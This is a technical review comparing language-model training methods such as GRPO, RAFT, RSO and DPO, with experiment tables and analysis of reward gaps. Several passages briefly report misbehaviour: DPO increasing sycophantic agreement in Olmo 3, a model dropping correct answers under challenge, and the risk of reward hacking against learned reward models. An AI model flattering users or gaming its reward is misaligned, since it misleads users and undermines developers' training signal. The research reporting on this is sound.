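More recent comparisons use mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The usual opponent of positive-only training there is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an online reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the model more likely to give the above-average ones and less likely to give the rest. Each answer's weight is

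A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of eight answers is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the right answer has a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the prompt has no effect on training.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with RAFT and several other methods on a set of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the current model generated four answers to each of 1,024 problems. Reinforce is a simpler online method that weights right answers by +1 and wrong ones by −1. RAFT++ is RAFT with two corrections for changes in the model between sampling and training. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks.

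| Method | Trains on wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | – |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models without training on any wrong answers. Iterative DPO, the only method in the table that trains on preference pairs, did worse than plain RAFT.

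Xiong and colleagues then modified Reinforce one piece at a time to find out why GRPO beats it. Removing the prompts with no correct answer brought the largest improvement. Removing those with only correct answers helped little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. Wrong answers thus did the most harm on prompts where the model had produced no right answer. In the toy model, lowering the probability of one wrong answer raises the other answers in proportion to their current probability, so if the model rarely gets a problem right, most of the probability moves to other wrong answers.

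This finding explains GRPO's advantage over Reinforce but not over RAFT, which also drops prompts with no correct answer. Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's small remaining lead to exploration. RAFT++ learned faster at first, then slowed after about 100 iterations. By then its entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, had fallen sharply. Changing the limits on each update to preserve entropy improved RAFT++ later in training, which suggests that developers can get part of the benefit of wrong answers without training on them.

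Two other papers support the link with exploration. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcing only right answers made a single attempt more likely to succeed but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would. Penalising only wrong answers improved both. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found that in PPO and GRPO the push against bad answers mainly counterbalances the push towards good ones, which is consistent with a role in sustaining exploration. In DPO, the push against bad answers acted as a restraint early in training and only later shaped how the final model handles unfamiliar inputs.

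### A preregistered test of filtering against GRPO

A comparison from October 2026 favours GRPO much more strongly. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, registered the main hypotheses before training Qwen3-4B-Base on short counting puzzles. The positive-only method was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps every correct answer instead of one per prompt. It used 192 samples per prompt from the starting model and the best of nine hyperparameter settings for each set of prompts. GRPO used one published recipe without tuning.

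In the main comparison, on 73 prompts that the starting model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% on the test problems and filtering reached 66.9%. The starting model had scored 67.3%, so filtering did not improve accuracy. GRPO also led by 8 to 9 points on two other sets of 100 prompts, where both methods had the same number of samples.

The 73 prompts were those with both right and wrong answers among eight samples, which are the prompts GRPO can learn from. Chaudhry had predicted that filtering on these prompts alone would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, it scored 2.7 points lower than filtering on the wider mixed set, so GRPO's choice of prompts does not account for its lead in this experiment.

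Sampling again from the improved model helped. Three rounds of filtering and fine-tuning reached 70.1%, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. However, Chaudhry added this run after seeing the test results, and the gain is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which scores could change when the same model was evaluated on a different machine.

The other 70% of the gap doesn't measure what wrong answers contribute, because GRPO also sampled from a fresh model 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate and received more samples on those 73 prompts. Chaudhry's filter also let easy problems dominate. On the mixed prompts, about a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers kept for training. Most of GRPO's improvement on those prompts came from hard problems. A cap on correct answers per problem, like the limit of ten in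 ReST-EM, might have narrowed the gap.

Fresh samples may explain why the two studies disagree. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model at every iteration, using hundreds of thousands of problems, and found that positive-only training nearly matched GRPO. Chaudhry's filtering method trained for several epochs on old samples from at most 100 problems. This suggests that more Grow steps could give ReST part of the benefit that other methods get from rejected answers, provided that the reward stays accurate.

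### How far these results apply to learned reward models

That condition is easy to meet in mathematics, where an answer marked wrong almost always is wrong. A learned reward model makes many more mistakes, so some of the answers that RSO makes less likely are better than the ones it makes more likely. Consistent errors, such as the credit for emoji in RAFT, are a greater danger, and the headings experiment shows how much DPO can amplify a small consistent difference.

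An unintended difference of this kind may explain a side effect in Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter model flattered users by agreeing with them more than twice as often after DPO as before. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the change. Training only on pairs that treated the larger Qwen model's answer as the better one led to a higher rate of flattery than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

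The benefit of dropping prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong also doesn't carry over directly from checkers to reward models. A checker gives eight wrong answers the same reward, so GRPO gives them zero weight. A reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. If four answers score 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, GRPO gives them the same weights as if they had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, because it divides by the standard deviation. RS-DPO's minimum gap would discard all the pairs from the first group. It therefore removes some of the prompts on which the reward model's scores don't usefully separate the answers.

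Learned rewards pose a further problem for online methods, which keep optimising against the same reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek as saying that it left a neural reward model out of R1's reasoning training because of the risk of reward hacking at large scale. GRPO's lead on counting puzzles is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with ReST on a chatbot's helpfulness. The loss of variety under positive-only training is more likely to carry over, because it comes from repeatedly concentrating probability on selected answers, however those answers were scored.

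### Filtering first and contrast afterwards

Developers often fine-tune on good answers first, then use a method that also learns from bad ones. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning on selected successful solutions before the main reinforcement learning stage. Some of these solutions came from preliminary reinforcement learning runs. The Olmo 3 team put DPO between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that reinforcement learning gained more when it started from the DPO model than directly from the fine-tuned one.

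Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the product of a chemical reaction and measured how much each stage of training contributed. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning raised accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%. They then sampled eight solutions per reaction from the fine-tuned model and fine-tuned on the correct ones, which added 7.9 points. DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions added another 3.9 points, bringing accuracy to 42.8%.

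Going straight to DPO without the filtering stage produced only about half of the combined 11.8-point gain. A weak model probably needs to produce correct solutions more often before it can learn much from contrasts between right and wrong ones. A 27-billion-parameter model was already correct on 85.8% of its samples after the first stage, and the two later stages improved it little.

In the DPO stage, Aneesh and colleagues added a small next-token term on the chosen answers to keep their probability from falling. As the rejected answer in each pair, they picked the wrong solution whose product most resembled the right one. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence from Hamdan and Yuret that models learn more from near misses than from random errors.

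DPO also weakened the model in ways that overall accuracy doesn't show. Accuracy on oxidation reactions rose by 16.3 points during filtering, then fell by 20.0 during DPO. The model also became more likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. Telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, lowered its accuracy by 4.1 points before DPO and 9.2 after.

Some recipes reverse the order, using positive-only training or distillation to consolidate what a model has already learned through reinforcement learning. Kuaishou's *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes training a recommendation model with reinforcement learning on one domain at a time. The developers then combined the domains, either by fine-tuning on selected answers or by on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's probabilities for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)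 reports a similar process, with fine-tuning and then GRPO for each specialist model, followed by on-policy distillation to merge them.

The choice of algorithm may matter less than this debate suggests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a standard sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and credits essentially all of its gains to larger, more varied and more easily verified training data. *RIFT* (2026) falls between the two camps. It keeps all the sampled answers in one fine-tuning stage and weights them by reward, so that poor answers have a reduced or negative influence.

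### An experiment that would settle the question

No experiment has isolated the value of rejected answers under a learned reward model. A decisive one would start every run from the same SFT policy, sampled answers and scores. The first run would fine-tune on the best answer to each prompt, with a KL penalty to keep the model near the SFT policy, as DPO's reference model does. The second would use DPO to prefer those best answers over the worst ones. The third would also use DPO, but pair each best answer with one that scored almost as high. If the third run did as well as the second, any advantage over the first would be due to the DPO loss, because rejected answers that scored almost as high give little information about what to avoid. A fourth run would use ReST on the same samples, with its full schedule of thresholds.

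Each method would need its own tuning and two runs, one on the original samples and one over several rounds with fresh samples. The resulting models would then be compared at equal KL divergence from the SFT policy, so that no method could come out ahead merely by training for longer. If the advantage of pairs disappeared after several rounds, rejected answers would mainly be a way to reduce the amount of sampling needed. If the advantage persisted, it would mean that the model learns something from rejected answers that it cannot learn from good answers alone.

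## Whether pairs from the target policy train better than pairs from the starting model

RSO and RS-DPO both build pairs from the model's own answers, but only RSO first selects answers to approximate the target policy. Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether this selection helps. In their experiments, RSO's pairs always trained a better model than pairs sampled directly from the SFT model, usually by one to three percentage points. Their statistical argument does not explain this advantage well. A simpler explanation is that comparing good answers with one another helps, whether or not they follow the target policy.

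### Three sources of pairs

Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model on existing human comparisons, on pairs of SFT samples and on pairs from RSO's sampling. The reward model labelled the last two sets. With the DPO loss, PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's answers to the reference answers at these rates:

| Source of pairs | Summaries, 770M policy (%) | Dialogue, 770M policy (%) | Summaries, 11B policy (%) | Dialogue, 11B policy (%) |
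|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 67.7 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 52.8 |
| SFT policy | 69.0 | 39.6 | 85.7 | 66.8 |
| RSO's sampling | 71.9 | 41.0 | 86.0 | 70.3 |

In dialogue, most of the gain came from replacing the existing comparisons with the model's own samples. That step added 15.6 of the smaller policy's 17.0-point gain and 14.0 of the larger policy's 17.5. But it changed the labels as well as the answers, since a reward model labeled the new pairs instead of human annotators. For summaries, it also changed the prompts and probably the amount of data. The human dataset had 93,000 comparisons, while four pairs for each of the 117,000 fine-tuning prompts would make about 470,000.

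The further gain from RSO's sampling was small but consistent. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two hinge losses. They also trained models to summarise news articles from CNN/DailyMail, using the reward model for forum posts and no reference summaries of the articles. RSO's pairs beat plain SFT pairs in all 11 automatic comparisons, by 0.35 to 3.5 points. These results are not independent, because many runs share a reward model and training pairs.

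### The human ratings

Human raters favoured RSO more strongly. They scored three answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 and picked the best, with three raters per prompt and a majority vote on the pick. For the DPO loss, the results were as follows:

| Source of pairs | Summaries: picked as best | Summaries: quality | Dialogue: picked as best | Dialogue: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human comparisons | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
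| SFT policy | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
| RSO's sampling | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

The picks exaggerate the differences in quality. An answer that is slightly but reliably better can win most of the votes, and the majority rule widens the margin further. On summaries, RSO was picked 48% of the time and plain SFT pairs 10%, while RSO's quality score was 0.28 points higher.

The raters also disagreed with PaLM 2-L about plain SFT pairs, which PaLM 2-L rated slightly above the existing comparisons on summaries but people ranked last, again with a hinge loss as well. In dialogue, RSO's sampling accounted for about half of the total gain in human-rated quality with the DPO loss, but only 0.04 of 0.27 points with the hinge loss. The ratings therefore support RSO but don't establish how much of its benefit comes from rejection sampling.

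### Good answers or the right distribution?

The main comparison gave RSO an advantage, because it chose its eight answers from 64 while the SFT baseline sampled only eight. Liu and colleagues tested whether the extra samples explained the result. They also tried a tournament, in which the reward model picks a winner from each pair, the winners meet in new pairs, and this continues until one answer is left. A tournament among 64 answers produces 63 training pairs, 31 of them between answers that have already won at least once. Win rates on summaries were as follows:

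| Answers per prompt | First-round pairs only (%) | All tournament pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 from the SFT policy | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| 64 from the SFT policy | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| 8 from RSO's sampling | 71.9 | 71.7 |

Using 64 plain samples instead of eight made almost no difference until the winning samples were also compared with each other, which added 2.2 points. RSO's best result was only 0.8 points higher than that. This gap is close to the noise in the evaluation, since the RSO paper reports win rates of both 68.5% and 69.0% for what appears to be the same model trained on eight plain samples. If PaLM 2-L judged about 6,000 summaries, the size of the validation set, 0.8 points would be roughly one standard error.

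A tournament does not sample from the target policy, so its success suggests that the exact distribution matters little. Like RSO, it compares good answers with other good answers, but RSO is more practical because it uses four pairs per prompt instead of 63. Favouring good answers too strongly can hurt results. In Liu and colleagues' earlier sweep, keeping only the top eight of 64 answers did worse than RSO at β = 0.5.

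### Reaching the target in several steps

If the target distribution itself matters, pairs sampled closer to it should train better. Xiong and colleagues tested this with their multi-step version of RSO, which approaches the target through a series of intermediate policies.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement. The table gives the reward model's average scores for responses to prompts like those used in training and to less familiar ones from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

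| Training | Familiar prompts | UltraFeedback prompts | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing pairs | 2.15 | 1.71 | 241 |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 240 |
| Repeated DPO with new labels | 2.67 | 2.46 | 263 |

The existing pairs came from a closely related model, and the 13-billion-parameter model had labelled them. RSO did slightly better, even though it relied on a separate reward model trained on those labels. But its answers were 14% longer, and reward models often give longer answers higher scores, so the small lead may not mean its answers were better.

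Multi-step RSO improved on ordinary RSO by 0.34 points on familiar prompts, and its answers were no longer than DPO's. It nearly matched repeated DPO, which collected 52,000 new labels during training. These results fit the idea that samples closer to the target policy are more useful. But multi-step RSO also trained for several rounds on fresh samples, so the extra rounds could explain the gain. An ordinary repeated DPO run with the same fixed reward model would have helped separate the two explanations.

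### Does the source matter with unlimited data?

With unlimited data and a fully flexible policy, DPO reaches the same optimum from any source of pairs that covers all the answers, so Liu and colleagues' maximum-likelihood argument gives no reason to prefer pairs from the target policy. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the optimum is the same for all such sources only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

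When preferences do not fit the formula, the source of the pairs does change the optimum. Chen and colleagues show that the best policy then satisfies, for every answer y,

E[P(y preferred to y′)] = E[σ(s(y) − s(y′))], with y′ drawn from the sampling distribution

where s(y) = γ log [π(y | x) / π_sft(y | x)]. The policy only has to reproduce each answer's average win rate against the sampled opponents. Answers with higher average win rates gain more probability relative to the SFT policy.

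Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. No Bradley-Terry rewards fit these preferences, because the first two would require B and C to be equally good. If the sampler draws all three equally often, and an answer paired with itself counts as a tie, A wins 57% of the time on average and B wins 60%. DPO therefore raises B more than A, although people prefer A to both alternatives. If C makes up less than a quarter of the samples, DPO raises A more than B.

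In this example, sampling fewer bad answers corrects the ranking. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO whose optimum has a simple formula. If one answer is preferred to every other, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank it first, and the distribution they construct favours preferred answers. But no fixed distribution works for every set of preferences, so the result does not show that RSO's target policy is the best choice.

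They also show that sampling good answers more often can make the trained policy more concentrated. Suppose two answers have rewards of 3 and 2. Against an opponent with reward −3, they win 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, which barely separates them. Against an opponent with reward 2.5, they win 62% and 38%. IPO bases its probabilities on average win rates, so stronger opponents shift more probability to the better answer. The corresponding result for DPO is weaker and covers only small changes in sampling. These results are better support for RSO's choice of good answers than the maximum-likelihood argument is, but the sharper distinctions also make the policy's answers less varied.

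RSO's own labels also depart from the Bradley-Terry formula, because the answer that the reward model prefers always wins.

### Limited models and limited data

A language model cannot adjust the probability of each answer independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO therefore finds a compromise that fits the most frequent pairs best. So the source of the pairs can matter even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and data are unlimited.

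Their example has three answers, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, with all three equally likely. Raising θ makes the first answer more likely but makes the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all the pairs compare the first and third answers, DPO raises θ because the first answer usually wins. At γ = 2, θ rises to about 0.5, the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 19%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.88.

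This shows the danger of badly unbalanced data, but it does not show that RSO pairs train better than plain SFT samples. Drawing both answers from the starting policy makes the three kinds of comparison equally common, and DPO then moves θ in the right direction. DPO also moves θ in the right direction when both answers come from the target policy. If the other two kinds were equally common, DPO would lower the best answer's probability only once comparisons of the first and third answers outnumbered each of them by nearly four to one.

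The strongest theoretical case for moving towards the target concerns limited data. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, assume exact Bradley-Terry preferences and a simple class of policies. They compare training on pairs from the starting policy alone with repeated DPO, which draws each new batch from the updated policy. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the answers that matter under the target, R bound the size of the required change, and ε be the acceptable error. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed grows as

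starting policy only: C / ε²

repeated sampling: the larger of R² / ε² and C · log(R / ε)

Ignoring constants and smaller factors, these come to 100,000 and about 5,000 when C = 1,000, R = 7 and ε = 0.1. The first batch must still be large enough to overcome poor coverage. After that, the updated policy gives good answers more often, so each new comparison provides more information about how to rank them.

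RSO is meant to produce more informative pairs without training an intermediate policy. But Kim and colleagues count comparisons labelled according to true preferences, whereas RSO selects answers using a reward model that must already score good answers higher. RSO's selection therefore adds no information about what people want, and can only help the policy learn the preferences the reward model has already captured.

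Even in theory, the target policy is not necessarily the best source of pairs. Once a reward model is available, it may be more direct to fit the policy to reward differences instead of win-or-loss labels. Kim and colleagues note that, in their simple setting, this can recover the target policy exactly from enough ordinary samples. They also propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover many kinds of answer. In their analysis, this gets close to the target policy in two rounds, regardless of how well the starting policy covers it.

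### What happens over repeated rounds

Repeated sampling has risks that RSO's single round avoids. Chen and colleagues study a process in which the latest policy supplies some of the next round's answers and may also become the new reference model. If people's preferences form a consistent ranking and the latest policy fully replaces the reference each round, a policy trained with IPO eventually puts all its probability on the top answer, even when samples from elsewhere are mixed in.

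Keeping some weight on the original reference model prevents complete collapse, but large updates can still leave little variety. If preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the policy may keep oscillating. Smaller updates, a fixed reference model and some older data make training more stable. Chen and colleagues find similar behaviour for DPO.

They also simulated these updates using human ratings of real model answers, with four answers per prompt. The results matched the theory across 4,924 consistent rankings and 118 cyclic ones, but the simulations did not involve training any language models. The practical lesson for a developer who repeats RSO is to keep the original SFT policy as the reference, as Xiong and colleagues do.

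### Recent tests of the model's own answers

Pan and colleagues define on-policy pairs as those generated by the model being trained or a recent checkpoint of it. Under this definition, both RSO and RS-DPO start with on-policy pairs, which become outdated as training proceeds. Recent experiments mostly compare on-policy pairs with answers from other models, so they test RSO's first step more than its rejection sampling.

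Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, used the same prompts and the same preference model to label both kinds of pair. This removes a weakness of Liu and colleagues' comparison. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after one or two rounds of DPO:

| Source of answers | Llama-3-8B (%) | Zephyr-7B (%) | Phi-2 (%) |
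|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Other models | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Other models, then own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own answers in both rounds | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3 learned more from its own answers, while Phi-2 learned more from other models' answers. Zephyr did best when trained on other models' answers first and then on its own. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied examples of what people prefer, and benefits from its own answers once those are good enough.

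Their further tests on Zephyr support this explanation. In the first round, answers from Llama-3 helped about as much as Zephyr's own, and the more varied collection helped more than twice as much. In the second round, the varied collection added only 3.0 points, while Llama-3's answers added 8.6 and Zephyr's own added 12.5. By then, quality mattered more than variety, and the model's own answers had an additional advantage.

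Sun and colleagues also suggest using a preference model to compare the policy's own answers with the existing ones, then training on whichever set wins more often. This method picked the better source in eight of the nine cases they tested with these three models.

The results for weak models seem to conflict with the RSO paper, where a 770-million-parameter policy gained far more from its own dialogue answers than from existing comparisons. Some of that gain may come from the change from human labels to reward-model labels. UltraFeedback's existing answers also come from a wider mix of models than those in the RSO paper's dialogue data.

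*CroCo* (2026) adds evidence that models train better on their own answers. DPO on answers from aya-3B improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, whereas training on EuroLLM-9B's own answers helped in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the answers, not their quality. However, aya-3B is the smaller model, so lower answer quality could still have contributed.

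Pan and colleagues describe a compromise in which developers generate one batch of the model's own answers before training and mix it with existing pairs. This mix may suit a model whose own answers are too poor or too similar to teach it much. RSO cannot solve that problem because it only selects from answers the SFT policy has already produced.

### Testing the target distribution itself

A fair test of RSO would use the same reward model and the same number of candidates, pairs and training updates in every run. It would compare three runs: one with RSO's eight answers, one with eight answers that have the same average reward but a different spread of rewards, and one with eight answers chosen at random from the same pool. If the first two did equally well and beat the random choice, the quality of the answers would explain RSO's benefit. If RSO's answers did best, their distribution would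 matter too.

The experiment should then enlarge the pool from 64 candidates to several thousand, which brings RSO's samples closer to the target policy without intermediate training. By Liu and colleagues' argument, this should help, especially when β equals γ, because the loss and the sampler then have the same target policy. A final run would train once on plain SFT pairs, sample again from the updated model and train a second time. Human judges or an independent model would need to compare the results at similar answer lengths and equal KL divergence from the SFT policy.

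## How large the reward gap in a pair should be

RS-DPO sets a minimum reward gap but no maximum, so in effect it treats wide gaps as better than narrow ones. Later papers disagree about whether wider gaps are better. Pairs with large gaps are less likely to be mislabeled, but pairs with small gaps may teach the model more, because it cannot yet distinguish the two answers. Very large gaps appear mainly when developers sample many answers, and they depend on extreme reward-model scores, which may be badly wrong.

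The experiments conflict partly because they measure different gaps. Pairs of a model's own answers work poorly for training when their reward-model scores are very close. Once the gap is moderate, improving the preferred answer seems to help more than choosing a worse rejected one. The evidence conflicts on how large the gap should be when it is computed from the policy itself.

### The reward gap and the implicit gap

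The reward gap compares two scores from the reward model, and it stays fixed during training. The DPO loss uses a different quantity, the implicit gap:

m = γ log [π(y_w | x) / π_sft(y_w | x)] − γ log [π(y_l | x) / π_sft(y_l | x)]

The loss for a pair is −log σ(m), and its gradient is

∇L = −γ · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)]

The factor σ(−m) sets the weight of the pair. It is 0.5 when m is 0, 0.27 when m is 1, 0.05 when m is 3 and less than 0.01 when m is 5. A pair that the policy already separates well therefore contributes little, while a pair that it ranks in the wrong order, with m = −3, has a weight of 0.95.

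The reward gap does not appear in this formula, and m starts at zero for every pair, so pairs with reward gaps of 0.5 and 5 initially get the same weight. The gap affects training only indirectly, through how reliable the label is and how easily the policy can learn to separate the answers.

Some papers use the policy's probabilities without a reference model, which can give a very different gap. Suppose the reward model scores two answers 3 and 0. The chosen answer has 100 tokens, with a log-probability of −120 under the policy and −125 under the SFT policy. The rejected answer has 60 tokens, with log-probabilities of −90 and −88. The reward gap is 3, and the implicit gap at γ = 0.1 is 0.7. Under the policy alone, the chosen answer's log-probability is 30 lower than the rejected answer's because the chosen answer is longer, but its average per token is 0.3 higher.

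### The case for large gaps

The simplest reason to prefer large gaps is that a well-calibrated reward model is less likely to mislabel pairs with large gaps. RS-DPO uses a gap threshold for this reason.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, offer another reason, which concerns speed. For a simple softmax policy, they derive an upper bound on the size of the DPO gradient after a given number of steps. They conclude that training converges faster on pairs for which the reward and the policy both show a large difference in the same direction. (As printed, the theorem limits the sampling weight of these pairs to less than 1, which would make them rarer than under uniform sampling. The conclusion holds only for weights above 1.)

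Fast convergence does not imply a better final policy. The bound improves because of the term σ(m)σ(−m), the curvature of the DPO loss, which is small when the policy has already separated a pair. The loss is nearly flat at large implicit gaps, so convergence is faster, but the policy also learns little from those pairs.

Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025), in *SeRA*, keep the pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward. They first train the policy on the whole dataset, then use it to compute the gap for each pair. The next round uses the pairs they keep, along with new pairs of the policy's own answers. To make a new pair, they sample several answers to a prompt and match the one with the highest implicit reward to the one with the lowest, so they need no separate reward model.

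Their main concern is label noise, because DPO treats every label as certain. That is nearly right when one response is clearly preferred but wrong when the two are close in quality. They also cite evidence that neural networks learn the main patterns in their data first and memorise noise later. In their tests, training on the pairs with the largest reward gaps gave higher win rates against the SFT model than training on every pair or selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores. This held for models from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, with four losses and four datasets. In a 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama model, selecting pairs this way also weakened the correlation between implicit reward and answer length.

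Pairs with large implicit gaps would contribute little if training continued with the original SFT policy as the reference. Ko and colleagues use the previous round's policy as the new reference. If training also starts from that policy, every implicit gap returns to zero and all pairs have equal weight again. However, the policy may have separated a mislabelled pair by memorising it, and the next round would then reinforce the error.

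*RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) also treats small and negative gaps as likely noise. It removes a pair if its gap is negative under the starting model and falls further after a trial run on the full dataset. It also removes some of the pairs whose gaps stay small. It measures the gap as the plain difference in log-probability, so a gap may start out negative merely because the chosen answer is longer.

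Ru and colleagues then arrange the remaining pairs so that every batch mixes large and small gaps. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, mixed batches gave a steadier training loss and a better result than batches of pairs with similar gaps. The full method, which also adds a loss term to widen gaps, improved length-controlled win rates by an average of 3.4% for models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, but this figure does not show how much the filtering contributed.

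### The case for small gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measure the same kind of gap as Ko and colleagues but make the opposite choice, keeping the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit gaps. They base this choice on the gradient, whose weight σ(−m) is greatest at zero among pairs with a gap of zero or more. The predicted preference is also most uncertain there, so the label carries the most information.

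However, they compute the gap with a different model from the one they train. They use a Llama-3 model that has already gone through preference training, with its SFT checkpoint as the reference. The model they train on the selected pairs starts with an implicit gap of zero on every pair, so the gradient argument applies only later in training, and only if the two models find the same pairs hard. The second condition has some support, because selecting pairs with Gemma 2 or Tulu 3 models produced reward models that were nearly as accurate.

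Qi and colleagues also rank gaps by signed value, so they pick the pairs with the most negative gaps first. In these pairs, the aligned model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label. Some will be hard pairs that the model gets wrong, and others will be mislabelled.

They tested the selection on four preference datasets, using DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The large-margin rule is SDPO, an earlier method that favors pairs where the policy margin is large and the reward model is confident.

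| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% of pairs | Random 10% | Large-margin rule, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 17.5 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 18.7 |

The model scored 2.6% before DPO, so a random tenth of the data already produced most of the improvement. Choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps added another 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each lead is within the sampling error of an 805-question benchmark, but the smallest gaps did better in all four comparisons. The large-margin rule never beat random selection, which is evidence against Ko and colleagues' approach, although SDPO is not the same method.

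The results were weaker when Qi and colleagues used the selected pairs to train reward models. Training on all the pairs gave higher overall accuracy on three of the four datasets. On SHP, training on the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps gave 70.6% accuracy, but training on only the lowest 5% gave 62.8%. The drop could be due to the smaller amount of data or to mislabelled pairs, which should be most common where the gap is lowest.

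### Pairing the best and worst of many answers

Xiao and colleagues varied the reward gap between paired answers from the model being trained. They sampled up to 400 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, an open reward model. They then ran DPO on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Their first test paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one as the number of samples grew. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% before training. The expected gaps assume normally distributed rewards.

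| Answers per prompt | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap, in standard deviations | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Win rate (%) | 45.2 | 46.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 42.0 |

More samples helped slightly at first and then hurt. None of the other three models improved steadily either.

Xiao and colleagues next sampled 200 answers per prompt and marked seven positions in each prompt's reward distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations (σ) on either side of the mean. They trained each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, for a total of 84 runs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored highest, at 48.18%, when answers near μ + 2σ were paired with answers near μ − 2σ. This was about 3 points better than the usual pairing of the best and worst of five answers. With a small gap, between μ + 2σ and μ +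 σ, the model reached only 34.63%. No pairing made any model worse than it was before DPO.

A partial repeat with 400 answers per prompt shows where the damage comes from:

| Chosen answer | Rejected: minimum | μ − 2σ | μ − σ | μ | μ + σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 42.0 | 49.1 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 28.4 |
| μ + 2σ | 39.4 | 50.7 | 48.4 | 46.8 | 35.2 | – |

The highest-reward answer was a safe choice for the chosen answer. With that choice fixed, performance was almost the same whether the rejected answer's reward was at the mean or two standard deviations below it. Performance fell when the rejected answer was very good or had the lowest reward of all.

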